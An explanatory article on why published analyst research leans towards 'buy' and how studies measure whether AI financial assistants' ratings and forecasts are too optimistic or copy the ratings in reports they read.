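# Do AI financial assistants inherit the optimism of published analyst research?

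## Why published analyst research leans towards "buy"

An AI financial assistant uses a language model to answer questions about investments, such as whether a share looks expensive or whether to buy it. Much of the writing about individual companies comes from analysts at brokerage firms, or from journalists who repeat them, and these analysts publish many more "buy" ratings than "sell" ratings. An assistant may well adopt some of their optimism. But "optimism" covers several different things in analysts' work, and in one of them the bias reverses shortly before a company reports its results.

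A sell-side analyst works at a brokerage or investment bank and publishes research on companies for the firm's clients, mainly fund managers. Analysts who work for the fund managers themselves are on the buy side. According to Su et al., sell-side analysts collect information about markets, industries and individual companies, then make stock recommendations, which spread through print and electronic media.

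A research report usually combines several pages of argument with a rating, a target price and earnings forecasts. The rating is buy, hold or sell, which some researchers call bullish, neutral or bearish. The target price is the share price the analyst expects, normally in twelve months. An earnings forecast is the profit per share the analyst expects the company to report for a given quarter or year. Investors call the average of all current forecasts or ratings for a company the consensus. These summaries leave out much of the analyst's view. As Kim and Lim (2026) point out in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, an analyst may expect stronger sales and weaker margins at the same time, and only the text of the report will show it.

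### Ratings, target prices and earnings forecasts

The lean towards buy is clearest in analysts' ratings. The data company FactSet counts current ratings on stocks in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies* (Butters, 2026) found roughly twelve buy ratings for every sell rating in June 2026. The information technology sector had the highest share of buy ratings, at 69%. Earlier editions of the article (Butters, 2018; Butters, 2025) give previous counts, and the lean has grown since 2018.

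| Date of count | Ratings | Buy | Hold | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2018 | 10,929 | 52.6% | 41.7% | 5.7% |
| 22 December 2025 | 12,696 | 57.5% | 37.7% | 4.8% |
| 18 June 2026 | 12,840 | 59.4% | 35.7% | 4.9% |

Any single figure for analyst bias depends on whose reports a study collected and from which years. *The Structure of Financial Equity Research Reports* (2024) cites two earlier studies, one that found 0.5% sell ratings among reports from 1997 to 1999 and another that found 14%. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) counted 0.29% bearish ratings in the 8,868 reports they gave to language models.

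Analysts can rate far more stocks "buy" than "sell" and still be mostly right if "buy" means the price will rise, because share prices rise in most years. But many firms define a buy as a stock that will beat an index or its industry. By that definition, a ratio of twelve buys to one sell across a whole index can hardly be correct.

Target prices can be too high even where the rating is sensible. In late March 2026, FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) combined analysts' targets for individual companies and found that they implied a 28.9% rise in the S&P 500 over twelve months, nearly three times the index's long-run average yearly return. Some of that gap arose because prices had fallen over the preceding month. When prices fall and targets don't change, the implied gain grows even though analysts are no more optimistic. Analysts leave most targets unchanged from one report to the next. Kim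 and Lim studied 41,640 reports that one global brokerage issued between 2017 and 2026, and found that 62.6% repeated the previous target.

Comparing price targets with later share prices is a fairer test. In the study where 0.5% of ratings were sells, share prices reached the analysts' target within a year in only 54% of cases. US share prices were climbing steeply in the late 1990s, which if anything made the targets easier to reach.

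Earnings forecasts follow a different pattern because analysts keep revising them until the company reports. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) examined how analysts start too high, cut their forecasts as the announcement approaches, and end with a forecast the company can beat. For example, if the consensus forecast for annual profit is $5.00 a share in January and $4.60 just before the company reports $4.70, the January forecast was 30 cents too high and the last one 10 cents too low. The walk-down was steepest where the company or its insiders sold shares after the announcement, perhaps because managers who stood to gain from a positive surprise helped bring the forecasts down.

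Analysts' earnings forecasts tend to be too high a year ahead and too low just before companies report, so anyone who calls analysts optimistic about earnings has to specify the horizon. According to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* of May 2026, 84% of the S&P 500 companies that had reported first-quarter earnings by early that month had beaten the consensus, compared with averages of 78% over five years and 75% over ten. If analysts' last forecasts sat in the middle of the likely results, companies would beat them about half the time.

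Analysts do not always cut their forecasts. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* of September 2026 reports that analysts raised their third-quarter forecasts during that quarter, when the index was heading for its third straight quarter of earnings growth above 25%. In December 2025, FactSet had asked in *Earnings Insight* (2025) whether the 2026 forecast, a record $309.22 a share for the index, was too high. With growth on that scale, that forecast may well prove too low.

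### Where the lean comes from

The oldest suspicion is that investment banking business biases analysts. Banks earn large fees from underwriting (selling a company's new shares to investors), and a company has little reason to choose an underwriter whose analyst tells clients to sell its shares. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) compared recommendations on newly public companies from analysts at the underwriting bank with those from analysts elsewhere. The underwriters' analysts issued more buys, and the shares they recommended did worse afterwards than those recommended by unaffiliated analysts. The poor returns show that the underwriters' analysts were too optimistic, but the extra buys alone do not prove that bankers pressured them, since a bank might have won the business because its analyst already admired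 the company.

The evidence is weaker outside share offerings. Agrawal and Chen (2004) and Iskoz (2003) found no general sign that analysts at investment banks were more biased than analysts at independent research firms.

Brokerages without a banking arm also have a motive for optimism, because they earn trading commissions. Any client can act on a buy rating, but a sell rating is useful only to clients who already own the stock and the few who will sell it short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply). Optimism therefore brings in more orders. Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) found in *Which Types of Analyst Firms Are More Optimistic?* that analysts at brokerages with no underwriting business were more optimistic than analysts at firms that had one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that banking fees explain most of the lean towards "buy".

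Analysts also rely on executives at the companies they cover to return their calls, meet their clients and take their questions. A sell rating puts this access at risk. Mayew (2008) studied companies' earnings calls and found that managers more often let analysts who rated the company favourably ask questions. An analyst who loses access may also know less about the company, which can make their research less accurate.

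Analysts also have a career incentive to be optimistic. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed analysts as they moved between brokerages. Accuracy helped analysts' careers, but among those of similar accuracy, analysts whose forecasts were above the consensus were more likely to move to a more prestigious firm.

The motives described so far all lead analysts to write more favourably than the evidence allows, but dropped coverage can produce a surplus of buy ratings even if every analyst is honest. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage*, found that analysts tend to take up companies they view favourably and stop covering those they view unfavourably. If an analyst follows ten companies, comes to dislike three and drops them without publishing sell ratings, the average rating rises even though the remaining seven may all be sincere.

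Incentives may not explain all of the optimism. Groysberg et al. (2012) cite earlier work on a large investment firm whose buy-side analysts made more biased and less accurate earnings forecasts than sell-side analysts did, even though they had no underwriting clients or commissions to consider. This is only one firm, but its example suggests that analysts could also be optimistic because they are enthusiastic about the companies they study. Other research suggests that the optimism is sometimes deliberate. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reviews evidence that analysts may publish optimistic recommendations while giving fund managers more accurate information than they publish.

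### What a rating is still worth

Ratings still carry information despite this bias, and the evidence for that is about as old as the evidence of bias. Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, studied new buy and sell recommendations from major US brokerages. Prices moved sharply at once, although few of the recommendations coincided with fresh public news. Prices then drifted further in the same direction. After a buy, they rose briefly, by another 2.4% on average. After a sell, they fell another 9.1% over six months. The larger drift after a sell fits analysts' incentives, because if publishing a sell can hurt an analyst, he or she will probably do it only when the grounds are strong.

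Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and Trueman (2001) tested whether investors could profit from analysts' consensus ratings. They sorted stocks into five groups by rating and adjusted each group's monthly return for the market's movement, company size, the ratio of book value to market price, and recent price momentum. The best-rated group earned 34 basis points (0.34 percentage points) a month more than those factors would predict, and the worst-rated group earned 41 basis points less, according to the summary in CFA Institute's *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?* (2001). Buying the best-rated group and selling the worst-rated therefore earned about 9% a year before trading costs. But the average company changed groups 3.8 times a year, so the strategy required frequent trading, and no reliable profit remained after costs.

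The method ranks stocks against each other, so inflating all ratings equally does not affect its results. Even if a buy rating is not evidence that a share will do well, it can still be evidence that the share will do better than one rated hold.

Both a change in an analyst's rating and the new rating itself carry information about a stock's later returns. In *Ratings Changes, Levels, and Analysts' Recommendations*, Barber, Lehavy and Trueman compared stocks that analysts had upgraded by one step. Stocks upgraded to buy or strong buy went on to earn an abnormal return of 2 basis points a day, while those upgraded only to hold or sell earned 0.1 basis points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

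The wording of reports also helps predict what analysts will do next. Kim and Lim had a language model score each report on ten questions, from earnings growth to regulation, and used the scores to predict whether the analyst would next raise or cut the target price. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on the last revision and the company's sector reached 0.621 for raises and 0.579 for cuts. Adding the language model's scores increased these figures to 0.640 and 0.612. The gains are modest and apply to predicting analysts' revisions, not share prices.

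It is less certain how much of this value reaches investors. *Vice or Advice* (2008) argues that returns measured after a recommendation may be a poor guide to investors' actual profits, because studies of these returns assume a fixed pattern of buying and holding that real investors may not follow.

The effect of the lean towards "buy" also depends on how investors read the ratings. In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) used large and small trades as stand-ins for professional and private investors, and compared the trading that followed each rating. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did little after a "buy" and sold after a "hold", as though they moved every rating down a notch. Small traders took the ratings literally and bought after a "buy". Large traders also discounted ratings from underwriters' analysts further, while small traders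 did not. The lean towards "buy" therefore mostly harms readers who take ratings literally, because a fund manager who habitually discounts them can largely correct for it.

### The rules since 2003

US regulators had acted before that study appeared. During the boom in internet shares in the late 1990s, investment bankers allegedly influenced analysts to write favourable reports that would attract banking business, according to a regulator's statement reproduced in Markets Media's *SEC Amends Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, and other authorities reached a settlement with twelve investment banks and two individuals. Roland's *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement* (2025) puts it at $875 million. The banks also took on lasting duties to keep strict barriers between research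 and banking, fund independent research and make standard disclosures, according to Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) describes one of these barriers, a communications firewall.

Those duties no longer apply. The banks asked to be released from them, and the SEC consented on 5 December 2025 (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). A federal court has since approved the change, according to *Time to Move On* by Robert Cook, president of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body for US brokerages. The main reason for the release was FINRA's Rule 2241, which took effect in two steps in September and December 2015 (FINRA, *Regulatory Notice 15-30*, 2015). It replaced an earlier FINRA rule, *2711. Research Analysts and Research Reports*.

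FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, which remains in force, bars bankers from reviewing reports before publication, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. It also bars firms from promising favourable research to win business and from retaliating against an analyst whose negative report hurts them. A company may check a draft about itself only for factual accuracy. A firm that stops covering a company must tell its customers and, where practicable, publish a final report with a final rating, which makes it harder to drop coverage quietly. However, the rule does not require firms to start covering companies they dislike. It is also less strict about the influence of commissions. The committee that reviews an analyst's pay must consider how the recommended shares performed, but also the opinion of the sales force.

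The disclosure rules are the most useful ones for readers. Every report with a rating must state what share of all the firm's ratings are buys, holds and sells, and what share of the companies in each category were recent banking clients. It must define each rating in line with its plain meaning. If the firm has rated the stock for at least a year, the report must also include a price chart that marks each change of rating or target. Readers can then see whether the firm gives buy ratings to only a few stocks or to three quarters of those it covers. Ratings were still unbalanced in the 2018 and 2026 counts, despite these rules. Disclosure may also distort the figures slightly. Zhang's review mentions evidence that analysts issue some sell ratings to make their distribution look better.

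Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to the end of the settlement, especially to losing the requirement that a chaperone attend every communication between researchers and bankers. Cook replies that the settlement covered only the original firms while Rule 2241 also binds more than 250 others, and that chaperones did not stop analysts at several settlement firms from improperly soliciting business before a proposed share offering in 2014. Cook is defending his own organisation's rule, but the 2014 case is a fair point. The share of sell ratings barely changed between December 2025 and June 2026, but that period is too short to settle the dispute, and a market-wide count would not reveal pressure on a single report anyway. Rule 2241 may also change, since FINRA's October 2026 agenda lists the research rules for streamlining, though no proposal is before the SEC yet.

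Analyst research can reach a language model without these disclosures. Rule 2241 excludes plain lists of current ratings from its definition of a research report, so such a list need not include the distribution of the firm's ratings. Researchers who prepare reports for a language model may also remove the disclosures as clutter, as Kim and Lim did. The remaining text can enter a model during pretraining, the first stage, when the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and again during post-training, when developers shape its answers with examples, human preferences or scored outcomes. It can also enter through retrieval when a user asks a question. The assistant fetches documents such as news or analyst reports and adds them to the prompt, the text the model processes before it answers.

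## Measuring whether an assistant's ratings and forecasts are too high

To find out whether an assistant's advice is too optimistic, a tester has to collect a set of its answers and compare them with a benchmark. Knowing that analyst research can enter the assistant at several points is not enough. The result depends on what the assistant must supply (a rating, a return forecast, a range or an earnings forecast), which stocks the test covers, how far ahead the assistant looks, and which benchmark the tester uses. Researchers have made these choices differently, which explains much of why some found language models too bullish while others found them more cautious than analysts.

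### Two definitions of optimism

A tester can compare a model's forecasts with what happened or with what analysts expected. Optimism against outcomes is the average amount by which the forecasts exceeded the results:

*optimism against outcomes = average of (model's forecast − outcome)*

Optimism against analysts uses the analysts' forecast, usually the consensus, for the same company on the same date:

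*optimism against analysts = average of (model's forecast − analysts' forecast)*

The difference between these two measures is the analysts' own optimism:

*optimism against outcomes = optimism against analysts + analysts' optimism against outcomes*

A model's forecast can therefore be lower than the analysts' and still be too high. In the earlier example, the consensus was $5.00 a share in January and $4.60 just before the company reported $4.70. A January forecast of $4.85 would be 15 cents below the consensus and 15 cents above the result. The opposite can happen just before the announcement. A forecast of $4.65 would then look bullish because it is 5 cents above the consensus, but it would be 5 cents below the result.

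Both measures keep the sign of each error so that errors in opposite directions cancel out, because a forecaster can be inaccurate without being consistently too high or too low. Many studies instead report the mean absolute error, which is a good measure of accuracy but cannot detect optimism, because it treats a forecast 10 cents too high the same as one 10 cents too low.

### What to ask for, and about which stocks

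Most users see ratings, but these are hard to score because a "buy" is not a number that can be compared with a stock's return. The usual method is to compare the share of stocks rated "buy", or the share of those ratings that were right, with the base rate. The base rate is the share of all stocks in the sample that rose, or that beat the market if that is what "buy" means. If an assistant rates every stock a "buy", the share of its ratings that are right equals the base rate.

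A model can rate every stock a buy without overrating them. Suppose each stock in a test has a 53% chance of rising over the next month and the model may answer only "buy" or "sell". A model that estimated those chances exactly would still answer "buy" every time, because that answer is always more likely to be right. Asking for the probability of a rise avoids this problem, so the tester can compare the average stated probability with the share of stocks that rose. Defining a buy as a stock that will beat its index also helps, because the stocks in an index cannot all beat it.

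Rankings have the opposite weakness. They can show that a model favours the wrong stocks, but not that it expects too much from stocks in general. If a model must put ten stocks in order, its ranks always average 5.5, however bullish or bearish it is.

Numerical forecasts are better suited to the question. Earnings forecasts are the easiest to compare with analysts' work, because analysts publish them for fixed periods and the company later reports a figure. Forecasts of share returns are closer to what investors want to know, but returns vary so much that a test needs many cases to distinguish a modest bias from chance. Asking the model for a range as well as a single figure shows whether it allows for enough uncertainty.

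The choice of stocks can bias any of these tests. A list of companies that are large and well known today leaves out those that shrank or failed, so past returns on the list are higher than an investor at the time could have expected. This makes a bullish model look more accurate than it is.

### GPT-4o's return forecasts

The most direct test against outcomes used individual stocks and a one-month horizon. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) drew 50 months at random from 1926 to 2023 and picked ten stocks in each, one from every size group. For each stock, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, up to ten years of monthly returns without naming the company. They asked for its forecast of the next month's return, a low figure that the actual return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of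 exceeding. GPT-4o gave usable answers in 485 of the 500 cases.

The forecasts averaged 2.0% a month, compared with 1.38% for the past returns in the prompts and 1.12% for the returns the stocks went on to earn. Compounded over twelve months, 2.0% a month is about 27% a year and 1.12% is about 14%. On $10,000, that is a gain of roughly $2,700 at the forecast rate and $1,400 at the actual rate. These annual figures are slightly too high, because volatile returns compound to less than their average suggests.

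The evidence that GPT-4o's forecasts were optimistic is stronger when they are compared with past returns than with the returns that followed. GPT-4o was given only each stock's past monthly returns, and its forecasts exceeded the average of those returns by 0.61 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. The forecasts exceeded the returns that followed by a larger margin, 0.88 points, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine (p = 0.11).

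The uncertainty comes from variation in stock returns rather than from the model. Monthly returns in the sample had a standard deviation of 11.17 points, so an average over 500 cases has a standard error of about half a point (11.17 divided by the square root of 499). Chen and colleagues note that the gap was highly significant in an earlier run with 10,000 prompts, a number they reduced to make room for more robustness checks. With 50 stocks instead of 500, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and a bias of more than ten percentage points a year would be very hard to detect. Stocks also rise and fall together within a month, so adding months helps more than adding stocks.

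GPT-4o forecast higher returns for stocks with better records, but its forecasts exceeded the historical average by the most for the stocks with the weakest records. Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative, whereas half of the stocks earned zero or less in the following month. This is weaker evidence of optimism than it looks, because an expected return is an average over good and bad outcomes, and few investors would hold a stock whose average was below zero. The stronger evidence is that the forecasts were also too high further up the distribution, with a median of 2.12% against a median historical average of 1.29%.

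If GPT-4o had judged the uncertainty correctly, 80% of returns would have fallen between its low and high figures, but only 69.3% did. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of each stock's past returns would have captured 78.0%. Of all returns, 19.3% were above GPT-4o's high figure and 11.4% were below its low one. Individual stocks occasionally make very large gains, and GPT-4o's high figures allowed too little for them, averaging 10.3% compared with 14.1% for the historical 90th percentile.

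The same answers were therefore too high about the average return and too low about the best outcomes, a pattern Green also described in the models in a January 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*. A tester who asked only for a good-case return could have concluded that GPT-4o was too cautious. Chief financial officers did worse on ranges in one survey that Chen and colleagues cite, where their 80% ranges for the market's return contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

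GPT-4o's forecasts also follow recent returns. Chen and colleagues used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by the return they expected over the next week. They gave GPT-4o the previous twelve weeks of returns for the same stocks. When a stock's latest weekly return was ten percentage points higher, GPT-4o ranked it about 3.9 places higher on average, and the human players ranked it about 1.3 places higher. Actual returns did not continue the latest week's move, and they partly reversed the moves of two to four weeks earlier.

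Human players reacted more strongly to losses than to gains, while GPT-4o gave slightly more weight to gains than to losses in the latest week. The pattern was much the same when the researchers relabelled the returns as changes in company cash flow, so it does not seem to depend on anything GPT-4o had learned specifically about shares.

In a separate test, GPT-4o forecast the direction of the whole market. For each of 438 months between 1987 and 2024, it received the last twelve monthly returns of the S&P 500 and predicted whether the market would go up, stay level or go down over the next six months. With these answers scored as 1, 0 and −1, its average was 0.37. The American Association of Individual Investors asks its members the same question, and over the same months the bulls outnumbered the bears by only 6.5 percentage points, equivalent to a score of 0.065. By this measure, GPT-4o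 was far more bullish than private investors. However, the investors could read the news, while GPT-4o had only the twelve returns, which were mainly positive in most years.

Recent returns also affected these answers. A rise of five percentage points in the latest month's return raised GPT-4o's score by about 0.46 and the investors' score by about 0.07, although past monthly returns did not predict returns over the next six months. Answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 with GPT-4o's.

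A model that extrapolates will look more optimistic after a rally than after a slump, so a test that covers only one kind of market is a poor measure of the model's usual optimism. The result can also depend on whether the tester or the model already knows what happened next. Chen and colleagues withheld company names partly to keep the model from using such knowledge, and they found much the same extrapolation in contests dated after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. Rewording the prompt did not remove the optimism.

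### Live ratings from three models

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and most people don't consult an assistant by giving it a list of anonymous returns. Zhang's record of daily buy and sell calls is closer to ordinary use. It covers Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026, and includes how often each model issued a sell call.

| Source of calls | Buys and sells | Sells | Share of sells |
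|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,109 | 20 | 1.8% |
| Gemini | 685 | 58 | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek | 746 | 205 | 27.5% |
| Zhang's own calls | 833 | 3 | 0.4% |

These percentages leave out holds, so they are not directly comparable with the usual figures for analysts. Without holds, sells made up 7.6% of analysts' ratings in FactSet's June 2026 count. Claude was more bullish than that, Gemini about the same and DeepSeek much less so. The comparison is rough, because analysts rate the whole S&P 500 over about a year, while Zhang scored the models' calls over 20 daily entries in the record, or about one month. Still, the three models differed so much on the same stocks that it is hard to describe AI models as having a single level of bullishness. The human in the table was more bullish than any of the models.

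Leaving out holds may exaggerate the lean toward buys. The sample contains 3,398 stock-days (one stock on one day) with a known later return and enough earlier prices to classify the market. Claude's buys and sells cover 879 of them. If most of the rest were holds, Claude said "buy" on roughly 26% of stock-days, well below analysts' 59% share of buys. Counting holds could therefore change whether Claude appears more bullish than analysts.

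The three models would have agreed less often if Zhang had counted holds as answers. Zhang measured agreement on the 189 stock-days when all three made a buy or sell call, and split these by whether the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, had fallen over roughly the previous month. All three calls were buys in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and in 95.6% after a fall. But DeepSeek made 205 sell calls in total, and most of them must have been left out because Claude or Gemini made no buy or sell call on those stock-days.

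An investor might take three matching answers as confirmation. They add little if the models make the same mistakes, and there is a standard way to work out how little. Suppose several forecasters have equally variable errors, and each pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The average of *n* such errors has a variance of (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times that of a single error. If the forecasters were independent, averaging *m* of them would cut the variance to 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that would be just as useful:

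*effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Zhang measured an average error correlation of 0.96 between the three models, where an error is a call that went the wrong way. The effective number of voters is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 3 / 2.92, or 1.03, so asking all three models was barely more useful than asking one. Each model was right about 60.1% of the time on these stock-days. A majority vote of three independent models with that accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time, but the actual majority vote was right 59.9% of the time.

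The correlation should not count as separate evidence that the models process information alike. If three models rate the same stock a "buy", they will all be right or all be wrong, however each reached its rating. Because nearly all the calls were unanimous, the correlation was bound to be close to 1. It does measure how little the extra opinions add.

Judging an assistant's accuracy requires the base rate, which is the share of stock-days that led to a gain. In calm markets, nearly all of Claude's calls were buys, and 48.1% of its calls were right. After a fall, 98% of its calls were buys and 62.8% were right. Claude's behaviour had hardly changed, but the base rate was higher after a fall, at 61.9% compared with 53.2% in calm periods. Buying every stock every day would have beaten Claude in calm markets and come within a point of it after a fall. Gemini's accuracy was similar, at 49.7%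 in calm markets and 64.0% after a fall.

Unanimous buys did better. They were right 61.9% of the time in calm markets and 69.0% after a fall, which is 8.6 and 7.0 percentage points above the base rates. Zhang also proves that this advantage must shrink to nothing as a shared bullish bias grows, however good the models' information is. For example, if all three models gave a "buy" rating on 97% of all stock-days when the base rate was 53.2%, those buys would be right at least 51.8% of the time, if the excluded 3% were all winners, and at most 54.8%, if they were all losers.

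The measured advantage is larger than that because the models did not make a call on every stock every day. In calm markets, all three made scored calls on only 100 of 2,085 stock-days. Their choice of which stock-days to skip may have been somewhat informative. Or the three may have made calls together mostly on stocks that move more than the market, which gain more when the market rises. Zhang found that the returns on each model's calls, taken separately, moved 1.2 to 1.6 times as much as the index.

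These results come from one author's record of 24 stocks, mostly in technology, over nine months with one serious sell-off. The author chose the stocks and added more during that time. The scoring periods overlap, since calls made on Monday and Tuesday are scored over mostly the same month, so the 189 three-way cases amount to far fewer independent tests. The record's great advantage is that nearly all the calls were live, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in advance. It is good evidence that these models seldom gave "sell" ratings together for these stocks, but much weaker evidence of how large the bias is elsewhere.

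### Forecasts beside those of analysts

Research that compares assistants with analysts gives a different impression. In *Can ChatGPT reduce human financial analysts' optimistic biases?*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's forecasts of the main measures of financial performance with analysts' forecasts and actual results for companies in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They concluded that ChatGPT can correct analysts' optimism.

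ChatGPT's forecasts were lower than the analysts', which were themselves higher than the actual results. This is consistent with the finding that GPT-4o expects too much from shares, because a forecast of moderate profits can go with a forecast of high returns if the share looks cheap. Leakage is a greater concern here than with live calls, because a model's training text may already include the results of large, widely reported companies.

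Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*. They started from 45,964 quarterly reports that US companies filed between 2001 and 2024 and tested 13 openly available models, all small by current standards. In the fullest version of the task, each model had to forecast the next quarter's earnings per share from management's discussion of the quarter, the company's rank on measures such as revenue, debt and cash flow, and a summary of analysts' existing forecasts.

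Wang and colleagues ranked each model's forecast by the percentage of individual analysts whose forecasts were no higher. If four out of ten analysts forecast the same as the model or less, the model's forecast is at the 40th percentile. The forecasts averaged the 43.4th percentile. Averages for the 13 individual models ranged from 36.6 to 49.3, so all of them tended to forecast slightly lower than the analysts.

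An average forecast near the middle of the analysts' range can hide many forecasts that fall outside it. Only 41.1% of the models' forecasts fell between the lowest and highest analyst forecasts, while 35.0% were below every analyst's and 23.9% were above every analyst's. A user who asked about a company in the last group would have received a very bullish forecast.

Wang and colleagues also tried a version in which the model started from the consensus and supplied only an adjustment, which it was told to keep near zero unless the report gave strong reasons for a change. As expected, this anchoring raised the share of forecasts inside the analysts' range, to 59.5%, but it also made the forecasts less accurate. Although the models shared a starting point, they spread further apart in how high or low their forecasts were, with average percentiles from 29.5 to 75.3.

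The average percentile rose from 43.4 to 54.3 with anchoring. The neutral point on this scale is above 50 because the calculation counts analysts who forecast the same figure as the model. For example, a model that exactly matched the middle one of five different forecasts would score 60. An average of 54.3 may therefore reflect neither optimism nor pessimism, and 43.4 may understate how far the direct forecasts sat below the analysts' forecasts.

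These models were a little less optimistic than analysts but, on the whole, less accurate, so lower forecasts alone don't show that a model is more accurate. Without anchoring, the strongest models beat the median individual analyst on only about 40% to 43% of companies. With anchoring, only one of the 13 models did so on more than half of companies.

### Why the answer changes sign

| Study | What the model supplied | Horizon | Against outcomes | Against people |
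|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, single stocks | Expected return | One month | Too high | No direct comparison |
| Chen and colleagues, whole market | Up, level or down | Six months | No measure of level | More bullish than private investors |
| Zhang | Buy or sell | About one month | Mostly buys, with accuracy near the base rate | More sells than the author |
| Li and colleagues | Company performance | Future results | Closer than analysts | Less optimistic than analysts |
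| Wang and colleagues | Earnings per share | Next quarter | Size of error only | Slightly below analysts |

The task accounts for part of the difference. The models in the earnings study started with the analysts' own figures and a recent report that discussed risks, while GPT-4o in the returns study had only a column of past returns. The way the data is presented can also change the result. Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o the last twelve months of the same stocks' history as pictures, using a line of prices or bars of monthly returns. Its forecasts were above the historical average with the bars and below it with the price line. The two sets of forecasts differed by 1.76 percentage points a month, almost three times the 0.61-point excess in the main test. Asking GPT-4o to forecast a price instead of a return made little difference.

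The same model can thus be optimistic or pessimistic about the same stocks, depending on the chart used. A tester should therefore present information in the form the assistant's users will see, and treat a result from any other form as a guess about how the product behaves.

Both measures depend on the time horizon. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the average monthly return over the next ten years, its answers averaged 4.11%, double its forecast for the next month. That is about 62% a year, which would turn $1,000 into roughly $125,000 over ten years, and almost no share grows that much. Optimism may therefore be worst on long-horizon questions, which matter most for retirement saving, though the model may also have handled an unfamiliar question badly.

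The bias in consensus earnings forecasts also depends on the horizon, because analysts are too optimistic early on and too pessimistic shortly before the announcement. A model that always forecast slightly below the consensus would therefore be more accurate than the analysts at the longer horizon and less accurate at the shorter one. Wang and colleagues collected forecasts for the next quarter, when the consensus has already lost much of its early optimism, so a lower forecast is not clearly more accurate.

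The definition of profit complicates this further. Wang and colleagues used earnings reported under US accounting rules, which include one-off costs such as write-downs. Analysts and the financial press often focus on adjusted earnings, which leave these costs out. A sudden write-down can make every forecast of reported earnings look too optimistic, even if analysts judged the underlying business correctly. A tester has to use the same definition for the model's forecasts, the analysts' forecasts and the actual results for the differences between them to be meaningful.

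Adding the analysts' bias from one study to a model's position in another is also unsafe, because the formula that links the two kinds of optimism holds only when all three figures refer to the same companies, dates and measure. Wang and colleagues have the necessary data, because they matched each model's forecast with the analysts' forecasts and the reported result. They published the absolute errors. Averaging the signed errors from the same data would show whether forecasts at the 43rd percentile of analysts were still too high, about right or too low.

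## Testing whether an assistant copies the rating in a report it reads

An assistant whose ratings match analysts' ratings may have copied them, or it may have reached the same view from the same facts. If it reads a research report before answering, a tester can investigate by changing the rating in the report and leaving the rest of the text alone. The full test has five steps:

1. Collect reports that state the rating in one identifiable sentence, and ask the model for its own rating of each company.
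2. Delete that sentence and ask again in a new conversation.
3. Put the sentence back with a false rating and ask again.
4. Repeat some requests with nothing changed, to see how often the answer varies by chance.
5. Compare the versions, both for how often the model agrees with the stated rating and for how often it says "buy".

The fourth step matters most in small tests. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that two models gave a different view of 7.0% of company filings, on average, when they processed the same text again.

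In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao tested 19 models on the three versions. Their 8,868 reports came from Yahoo Finance, covered nine industries, and averaged about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). Analysts rated 72.28% of the companies bullish and only 26 companies bearish. The paper lists the neutral share as 24.74%, but its count of 2,432 neutral reports gives 27.4%.

One of the reports opens with "We are maintaining our HOLD rating on Oracle Corp." The second version of the report omits that sentence, and the third changes "HOLD" to "SELL". The model's instructions were to act as an investor, analyse the report logically and give its own rating with reasons.

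### Agreement with true and false ratings

Hu and Zhao score each model by how often its rating matches the analyst's. They call this the herding score, although a match can also come from independent judgement, so "agreement score" is a safer name:

*agreement score = (1/N) × Σ I(mᵢ, aᵢ)*

Here *N* is the number of reports, *mᵢ* is the model's rating for report *i*, and *aᵢ* is the analyst's. The indicator *I* is 1 if the two ratings match and 0 if they differ. For the third version, *aᵢ* is the false rating.

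| Model | True rating stated | Rating removed | Agreement with false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 87.4% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 95.9% | 89.5% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.6% | 79.5% | 35.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.1% | 91.0% | 46.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 78.8% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 78.0% | 57.3% | 55.9% |

The models labelled GPT-5 and GPT-4 are GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1. All four commercial models now have successors, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants.

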